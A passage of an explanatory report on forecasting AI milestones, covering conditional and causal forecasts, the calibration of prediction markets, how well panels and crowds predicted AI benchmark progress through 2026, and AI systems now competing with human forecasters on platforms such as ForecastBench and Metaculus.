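The signal is the gap between the crowd's forecast and the projection, divided by the typical miss. It is positive when the gap points towards the scenario. The weighted total is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.2, so the crowd expects the world to move towards the scenario faster than past trends imply.

The method gives people short-range questions with clear answers, and a reader who disagrees with the result can see which indicator to dispute. The result still depends heavily on the specialists' choices. A recession would also cut job adverts for bookkeepers, and a specialist who gave pay a weight of 0.5, adverts 0.3 and software 0.2 would get an index of only 0.55. The index of 1.2 is also not a probability, and to get one the analysts would need conditional forecasts of the indicators. If such a fall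 in adverts is twice as likely when AI is taking over bookkeeping as when it isn't, someone who gave the scenario a 25 percent chance should raise that to 40 percent after seeing the fall.

Analysts can also find indicators by searching documents. IARPA's programme generated some of its questions from patterns in patents and scientific papers, building on FUSE, an earlier IARPA project. In AFCEA's *Decoding the Future for National Security*, Jason Matheny, who managed the programme and later ran the agency, described one such pattern, in which people stop spelling out a technical idea's acronym when the idea matures.

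### Conditional forecasts are not causal claims

Readers can easily mistake the conditional forecasts on a map for the effects of making something happen. For example, a map might include a law that requires safety tests for advanced AI, and the risk of a serious AI accident. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments are more likely to pass the law if progress is fast.

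| Progress | Chance of the law | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Slow | 20 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The law reduces the risk in both rows. Yet a good forecaster who doesn't know how fast progress will be should give a 25 percent chance of an accident if the law passes and 16 percent if it doesn't. This is because the law mostly passes when progress is fast, which is also when accidents are more likely. A minister who read those two numbers as the law's effect would vote against it. If the minister imposed the law regardless of the speed of progress, the risk would be 17.5 percent, compared with 25 percent if the minister blocked it.

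Two milestones can also be linked by a common cause. Suppose larger computers help AI both to prove theorems and to write software. Progress in mathematics would then be a good sign that progress in software was coming, even if neither helped the other. Someone who only wants early warning could use the conditional forecast as it stands, but a funder would not speed up progress in software by paying for research on theorem proving.

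A Bayesian network can't determine the direction of its arrows by itself, because it describes which events go together. A chain from A to B to C fits exactly the same probabilities as one from C to B to A. Learning that C happened, for example, raises the chance that A happened from 60 to 76 percent, even though many AI-run businesses in 2032 can't have improved an AI system's memory in 2028. Experts have to choose the direction of the arrows based on what they know about how one achievement would help with another.

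Organisers can get closer to a causal answer by asking for the accident risk under each combination of law and progress, as in the table. They can also ask people to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes, so that its passage does not depend on the speed of progress. Forecasts made this way are harder to score, because a parliament is unlikely to decide a law by coin toss.

### When the condition never happens

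Nobody can score a forecast of "B if A happens" unless A happens. If it doesn't, forecasters get no reward for their analysis, however careful it was.

This gives people little reason to work on unlikely branches. In the market with $b$ at 100, a trader who correctly raises "B if A happens" from 70 to 80 percent expects to gain about 1.5 points if A has a 60 percent chance, but only 0.13 points for the same work if A has a 5 percent chance. Unlikely branches may contain the events a government most wants to prepare for, such as a sudden jump in what AI can do. The organiser could make up for the difference by multiplying the stakes by 12, but its maximum loss would also grow by a factor of 12.

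One partial solution is to ask for forecasts both if the condition is met and if it isn't, so that one of the two can always be scored. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* describes a case from early 2020, when Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts of five US indicators, including economic output and deaths from COVID. Forecasters predicted each indicator twice, once in case Donald Trump won that year's election and once in case he didn't. The target dates were the ends of 2022 and 2024, so forecasters had to wait years to learn how accurate they had been. Asking for both forecasts works best when both outcomes are reasonably likely. If a condition has only a 5 percent chance of being met, the forecasts that get scored will mostly be the ones that assumed it wouldn't be.

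Another approach is to replace the conditional question with two others, the probability of A and the probability that A and B both happen, since both can always be settled. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the conditional forecast. In the chain, A has a 60 percent chance and both milestones together have a 42 percent chance, so dividing 0.42 by 0.60 gives the same 70 percent. With rare events, the division magnifies small errors. If A has a 2 percent chance and the two together have a 1 percent chance, B has a 50 percent chance if A happens. An error of half a percentage point in the joint forecast would change that to 25 or 75 percent, and few people can judge probabilities that finely.

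## How well panels and crowds have predicted AI milestones

The probabilities on a map of AI milestones are worth acting on only if such forecasts tend to be about right. Crowds on forecasting platforms do well on average across all subjects, but their record on AI is more uneven. Their most common mistake on AI has been to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

### Calibration on forecasting platforms

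Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, led what is probably the largest check of forecasting platforms' accuracy so far. His team compared 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects over ten years, with what later happened. The study first circulated as *The knowability of the future* and appeared in a journal in October 2026. Events that the platforms gave a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time, and other probabilities matched similarly well. In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) thought this was as accurate as anyone could ask for.

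NEWSru.co.il reports in *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) that forecasts already matched outcomes well a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate closer to the event, mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

An average over a million forecasts can hide errors that cancel out. The platforms overstated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and understated those in elections. For example, security events priced at 75 percent happened only about 63 percent of the time, according to Globes' interview with Gilead, *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*. About 80 percent of the questions were about sport and economics, so the overall result mostly reflects those two subjects.

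Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured how the meaning of a price varies by subject, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The method fits a line between the market's probability $p$ and the frequency $P$ with which events at that price happened:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, prices are right. If $b$ is above 1, prices are too close to 50 percent, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. On Kalshi, political contracts between two days and a week from settlement had a $b$ of 1.83. With that $b$ and an $a$ of 0, a price of 70 cents meant about an 83 percent chance. Weather contracts in their last hour had a $b$ of 0.69, so their prices were too extreme.

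Prices were also more compressed toward 50 percent when settlement was further away. The average $b$ across subjects rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before settlement. If the same held for AI milestones, a price of 10 percent more than a month ahead would imply a probability of about 5 percent. But Le has no separate category for AI or technology, and a month is short compared with the decades that a map of AI development covers.

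Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined 2,500 prediction markets with $2.5 billion in trades. They found that the markets were less accurate than their promoters claim and that Polymarket was the least accurate, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*

### Early forecasts of AI

The first Expert Survey, in 2016, covered 32 milestones. After ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with what had happened and judged the experts' overall sense of the pace "just right", but an overall verdict can hide mistakes about particular milestones. At that point AI could write a high-school essay but could not yet fold laundry or match people at the video game Angry Birds.

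In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money and 111 questions. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared the platform's combined forecasts with those answers.

Each forecast was a spread of possible values, so Prieto noted where in that spread the true value fell. If forecasters have no bias, a tenth of true values should fall in the lowest tenth of the spread, another tenth in the next, and so on. The forecasts for all 69 questions together passed this test, but Prieto found errors in opposite directions after splitting the questions by subject.

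| Subject | Example | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of language or image recognition | Too low |
| Computing power | Total capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers | Too high |
| Research papers | New papers in one branch of machine learning | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

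Prieto considers whether AI keeps doing better on tests than in the world, but doubts that all the other measures track AI. Most of the top supercomputers run scientific simulations, and some had none of the graphics chips that AI training relies on. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

The tournament's forecasts were not very good. Metaculus gives a score of zero for spreading probability evenly over the permitted range, and higher scores are better. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all settled questions of this type on the site. About 30 percent of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. When the crowd overestimated, it was often badly wrong, with the true value more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast than anywhere else below the midpoint.

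Prieto found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters on a question, which ranged from 25 to 100. This fits the calculation from LEAP's data that the first 50 or so people bring most of the benefit. An earlier series of AI questions, answered by top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, had an average score of 1.77. This is weak evidence that choosing forecasters carefully matters more than having many of them, because the series had only 11 questions, which may have been easier.

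Forecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities they gave to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
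| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

On average, experts gave these results a 24.6 percent chance and superforecasters 9.7 percent. The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled so far, which also cover climate technology and weapons.

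Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, an organiser should publish a simple trend line next to a panel's forecast so that readers can see what the panel added.

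These results seem to conflict with Gilead's finding that platforms overstate the chances of technology events, but the types of question may explain the difference. Many platform questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, such as a product launch, and launches often slip. A benchmark question asks how far a rising score will go, which doesn't require anyone to launch anything new if several companies already compete on the test. A crowd could easily overestimate the number of launches while underestimating benchmark scores.

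### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to predict AI's progress in 2025. It recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and social media. They were self-selected and had high expectations, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. Some participants also gave a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true value.

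| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87 percent |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88 percent | 80.9 percent | 87 percent |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62 percent | 82 percent | 70 percent |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60 percent | 72.6 percent | 86 percent |
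| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40 percent | 40.7 percent | 77 percent |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58 percent |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2 percent | 0.6 percent | 73 percent |

The forecasters were close on three of the five benchmarks, and on average their ranges contained the result about 81 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as they should have. This is the best evidence against the idea that everybody underestimates AI.

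The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. In December 2024, while people were still submitting forecasts, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30 percent below the eventual result and the median after it was around 10 percent above, so the errors partly cancelled when the forecasts were combined.

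LEAP's panelists began forecasting about half a year later. The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts and his own with later results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The task-length forecasts in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning they show a year's revenue at the current rate.

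| Question | Forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 94 percent in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53 percent at the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80 percent success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
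| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4 percent (most panelists) | 5.7 percent |

The forecast errors vary a lot in size. The two benchmark forecasts were far too low. The figures for work differ by less than two percentage points, and Todd's own range included the result. In May, the measured task length was still slightly below what experts and superforecasters had forecast, but more than seven months remained in the forecast period.

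Both tables include forecasts for FrontierMath. The AI Digest group expected a score of 40 percent by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more optimistic than most of LEAP, expected only 32 percent by the end of 2026. The AI Digest group, made up of a newsletter's readers, forecast more accurately than LEAP's carefully recruited panel, even though it answered earlier. Self-selection probably helped, because the readers who took part expected fast progress and progress was fast. In a slower year, the same bias would have made their forecast worse.

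Todd's selection of forecasts also affects the conclusion. He combined the LEAP questions he had answered, figures from his own March 2025 article, a well-known scenario, company leaders' statements and one mathematics question from the Expert Survey. These are not a random sample of AI forecasts, and a writer explaining why people underestimated AI will naturally notice striking underestimates. He does include his own successes and one possible overestimate, a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. Of his formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too low.

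Todd thinks company leaders predicted fairly well but were a little too optimistic. He estimates that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The scenario *AI 2027* describes an unusually fast path to very powerful AI, and Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly. But it projected that the largest AI company would earn only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

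### The milestone that arrived decades early

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 the Expert Survey asked AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

AI reached this milestone within two years. Todd writes that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community reports that it certified the proof the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann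 Hypothesis*, 2026).

Settling the question would depend on its exact wording. If a Millennium problem is only an example, a less famous problem could have met the standard sooner. If the criteria required AI to work alone, the Riemann proof might not count, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The gap of about 28 years would remain large under either reading.

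A median of 2054 is consistent with some chance of an early solution, since someone can give a 50 percent chance by 2054 and a few percent by 2027. Todd's estimate was 7 percent by the end of 2027. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 7 percent to many unrelated events will see about one in 14 of them happen, so one such surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration. The result is stronger evidence against the survey's typical respondent, who presumably gave an even lower figure.

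For a map, this miss is worse than an equally large error in the general pace of AI. If everything arrives twice as fast as expected, the milestones keep their order and the arrows between them may still be right, but here the order changed. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and producing new insights. FrontierMath scores reached 94 percent in the same month that AI apparently solved its first Millennium Prize problem, and two months before the Riemann proof. Anyone who had drawn a long arrow between these two milestones, and waited for the first before preparing for the second, would have had little or no warning.

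### Why so many forecasts were too slow

One possible explanation is that forecasters relied too much on past rates of progress. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months. Before the survey closed, METR measured a new model at just over three hours.

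Progress had already sped up in 2024, but Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge that would have looked good if progress had slowed, so the fact that his forecasts turned out too low is weak evidence of a bias.

Some forecasters made the opposite mistake and ignored past rates. Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for their Cybench forecasts and found that several had not extended the existing trend. They instead said that the test looked hard, or that companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were good at cyberattacks. Relying more on recent rates would have made their forecasts more accurate.

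The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey were too low because the starting figure was outdated and forecasters underestimated growth. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, part of which was months old, while the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure, which an organiser can easily fix, therefore accounts for roughly 40 percent of the shortfall, and underestimated growth for the other 60 percent.

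Todd also says he mistakenly treated exponential growth as linear. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can be as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will predict scores that are too low. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, a better rule near the top is to multiply the odds (the score divided by 100 percent minus the score) by the same factor each year.

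FrontierMath offers a way to test this. The score was 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. A forecast for September 2026 that extended the past year's progress would depend on the rule used to extend it and on the starting score chosen for late 2024. The starting score could be the 2 percent from before o3 or the 18.7 percent that o3 got in Epoch AI's own tests.

| Starting score | Adding the same number of points | Multiplying the odds by the same factor |
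|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 70 percent | 91 percent |
| 18.7 percent | 57 percent | 61 percent |

The true score was 94 percent, slightly higher than even the best of the four forecasts. Reading the curve correctly, rather than as a straight line, improves the forecast by 21 points with the lower starting score but only four with the higher one. Linear thinking therefore causes error, but the choice of where the trend begins matters at least as much. "Extend the trend" is precise enough to be a rule only if the organiser fixes the starting point in advance.

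The number of misses also overstates the evidence against the forecasters, because the misses have a common cause. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2, 20.1 and 2.3 percent. If one person held those beliefs and the results were unrelated, that person would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. But better language models raise all four scores. If the burst of progress needed for Olympiad gold would also bring about the other three results, the chance of all four is 2.3 percent, or about 1 in 43, which is still a bad miss but not an extraordinary one.

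Statisticians have a standard formula for this. If $n$ results have the same variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, they carry as much information about the average error as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With a correlation of 0.8, ten benchmark misses count for about 1.2. The average calibration of a million forecasts doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because most football matches have little to do with one another.

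Correlation does not explain everything, because forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in several periods: on Metaculus before 2023, in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP's 2025 survey. These periods overlap and involve many of the same kinds of model, so they may amount to two or three separate errors. By contrast, Asterisk judged the 2016 survey about right, and the AI Digest survey was close on most benchmarks. Together, these results support adjusting benchmark forecasts moderately towards faster progress, but they are too few to determine the size of the adjustment.

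Another cause may be that benchmarks attract effort. Some participants in the AI Digest survey pointed out that companies train their models to do well on the tests they cite in announcements. A new test that starts with a score near zero becomes a target, and scores may then rise faster than the underlying ability. This would help explain why forecasts of benchmarks and of wider effects have been wrong in different directions. But the participants' example, SWE-Bench Verified, was the only benchmark in that survey on which the median forecast was too high.

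### Economic effects and other technologies

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd, who agreed with them in his 2025 article, says none has appeared. The AI Digest group overestimated public alarm. Its median forecast for the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem was about three times the true figure.

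These forecasts deserve less credit than they seem to. National output and employment usually change slowly, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted no large effect. The useful test will come if AI begins to change employment, because a panel that has always predicted no effect yet will then have to predict the timing.

Forecasters could be right about the economy while badly underestimating AI companies' revenue because that revenue is small relative to the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, about a third of one percent of US output of roughly $30 trillion. Revenue can double several times before it makes much difference to national statistics. On a map of AI development, revenue and national output belong at separate points, with companies' buying decisions and changes in how people work in between.

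Forecasts of risk were less successful. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecast was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65 percent for models acting on their own. All three ratings went up. Many forecasters had doubted that models could invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by helping people with only basic training make a known kind of weapon.

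Experts sometimes overestimate technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters were far too optimistic about two climate technologies. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

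In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared older forecasts of energy costs with the costs observed in 2019. Experts and statistical models had both erred in the other direction, underestimating progress in almost all the technologies, but the models came closer. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, a simple trend line did about as well as experts.

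Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident about the future cost and performance of technologies, with too many results falling outside the ranges they predict. They propose combining the judgments of technical specialists with those of people who understand the wider conditions affecting a technology. For AI, that would mean asking engineers what a system could do and economists how fast firms would buy it.

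### From short-range accuracy to long-range views

Accuracy on questions settled within a few years has not yet shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, though organisers hope it will. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

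The questions covered several subjects, so a link that exists only for AI could have gone unnoticed. But the AI Digest survey covered only AI, and its results were similar. People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate. Those who expected this to happen later were slightly more accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

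Forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of forecasters who expect fast progress on tests but think that test scores are weak evidence of how close AI is to replacing human workers. A record of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show who is right about what the scores mean. Questions about later developments, such as whether firms reorganise around AI or whether AI speeds up research, would test the disagreement more directly, but most will take longer to settle.

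## AI systems as forecasters on the same platforms

AI systems now answer the same forecasting questions as people. By September 2026, the best were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions settled within a few months, and they cost far less. An organiser could use them to put a probability on every arrow of a map, provided they are also accurate on conditional questions and questions about AI progress.

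### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters, or bots, are language models inside a program that manages their research. In May 2026, METR's longest measured time horizon at 80 percent success was 3.1 hours. Suppose someone had asked then whether it would reach eight hours by the end of the year. A typical bot would go through these steps.

1. It splits the question into parts, such as how fast the time horizon has grown, which companies will release models by December, and whether METR has enough long tasks to measure eight hours.
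2. It runs searches on each part and discards pages that are old or irrelevant. Better bots search again after reading the first results.
3. It looks for a past rate. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches eight hours in late February 2027. If it doubles every four months, it gets there in late October 2026.
4. It makes several separate forecasts, often using models from different companies.
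5. Another model compares the reasoning behind these forecasts and settles on one number, or the program takes the median.
6. A formula corrects for errors in the bot's past calibration. Some bots also cap their answers, so that one misreading at 99.9 percent confidence can't wipe out months of good scores.

Cassi, a British startup, uses much the same sequence, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament and found that prize winners called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others. The top 15 spent about $1.40 per question.

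Much of the bots' advantage comes from how much they can read. Telling the Future, a blog whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another.

Developers can test a bot on past questions by giving it only information from before the outcome. But search results may include later information, or the model may have learned the outcome in training. Metaculus therefore distrusts early claims of superhuman accuracy that relied on such tests. Testing bots on questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet avoids the problem.

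### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. Half of them concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. It tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

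Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally work in teams and revise often. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. It acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

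Good Judgment also pointed out that the prompts for market questions include a recent market price, which a model could copy. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated what copying would score on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and answering "50 percent" every time scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
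|---|---|
| The benchmark's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given, so most would have improved by copying it. But the superforecasters saw the price too, and Cassi beat it by slightly more than they did. Even a bot that looked up the newer price on the day its forecast was due would have scored only 72.3, so copying can't explain all of Cassi's result. The evidence that either Cassi or the superforecasters truly beat the price is modest, because neither result remains significant after correcting for testing all 527 entries, and the human score is based on 57 questions.

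Good Judgment cites another test, by the Financial Times, in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest rate decisions. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these. The test covered only one subject, which is heavily traded. Some AI forecasters have made money on prediction markets, which requires disagreeing with the price and being right. FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi grew by 6 percent in about three months from $100,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but people hear about such returns because they are so unusual, so they are weak evidence of how the typical bot performs.

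### Tournaments against current human forecasters

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid using an old human baseline. Ten of the platform's best forecasters, known as Pros, answer some of the same new questions as the bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer and combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median. In spring 2026, the two teams had 99 questions in common.

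On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. The right-hand column of the table illustrates each average score with a single question on which the Pros gave the actual outcome a 50 percent probability. It shows the probability the bots would have to give that outcome to get that score.

| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | Bots' equivalent probability |
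|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7 percent |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9 percent |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9 percent |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4 percent |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9 percent |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Good Judgment's July reply cited Metaculus's statement that Pros led "by a large margin". That was a fair description of the seasons up to mid-2025, but it no longer holds.

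Individual Pros still did well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Large teams of bots did worse than small ones. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in the summer, equivalent to 44.3 percent in the table. In the spring, Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, while larger teams got steadily worse until they levelled off at about 50 bots. The bots added later were weaker forecasters, and a plain median gives them the same weight as the best. Anyone combining bots should therefore first select them by past accuracy.

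The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots, with about 50 questions a season. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the summer, bots came first, second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that it took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. It beat startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The Cups are weaker evidence than FutureEval because results based on so few questions depend heavily on luck, and the human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters.

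In all these tournaments, questions settle within months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that people still forecast better than AI systems over periods of years, but nobody has tested this rigorously. Asking a current model to forecast as if it were 2015 doesn't work, because the model can't reliably exclude what its training data contains about later years. A proper test would need a model trained without information about recent events.

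### Filling in a map at low cost

Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. At $3 each, the 272 conditional forecasts for the canaries map would cost $816. An organiser could repeat the exercise every month and see which arrows on the map had changed.

AI can also help to write the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates varied questions and later resolves them. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems already write their own questions. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Metaculus's new Autocast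 tool, which gives anyone a forecast on almost any question.

It is unclear whether the conditional forecasts would be any good. According to Astral Codex Ten, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed to misunderstand the concept. People at the institute expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new benchmark. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that Cassi has since said it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. Those sales don't establish the forecasts' accuracy, which can be tested only on questions that have resolved.

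AI forecasters could also help separate causes from coincidences. Ten yes-or-no background conditions, such as whether progress is fast or whether a recession has begun, have 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but a bot could forecast the effect of a safety law under each one. The institute is testing such forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real law. Good results would be encouraging, although AI research, unlike a game, has no known rules.

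Thousands of separate forecasts will also contradict one another. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which a bot gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but it isn't possible to tell from the numbers alone which forecast is wrong. The paper's remedy is to compare the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were highly consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event. An organiser could therefore try asking a bot to forecast closely linked milestones together, and use the remaining contradictions to decide which forecasts to check.

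### AI forecasts of AI progress

In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave about a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one within months, and Astral Codex Ten cites the forecast as an example of how such forecasters underestimate AI progress. A single miss is weak evidence of bias, but most human errors about AI benchmarks have also been underestimates.

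AI progress in forecasting also came early. In February 2026 the institute published the LEAP panel's forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Likely parity was announced in July 2026. Parity is an easier target than a clear win, and many superforecasters had warned that the benchmark's design favoured AI. Still, the institute's linear extrapolation in October 2025 had put parity in November 2026, only four months after the announcement.

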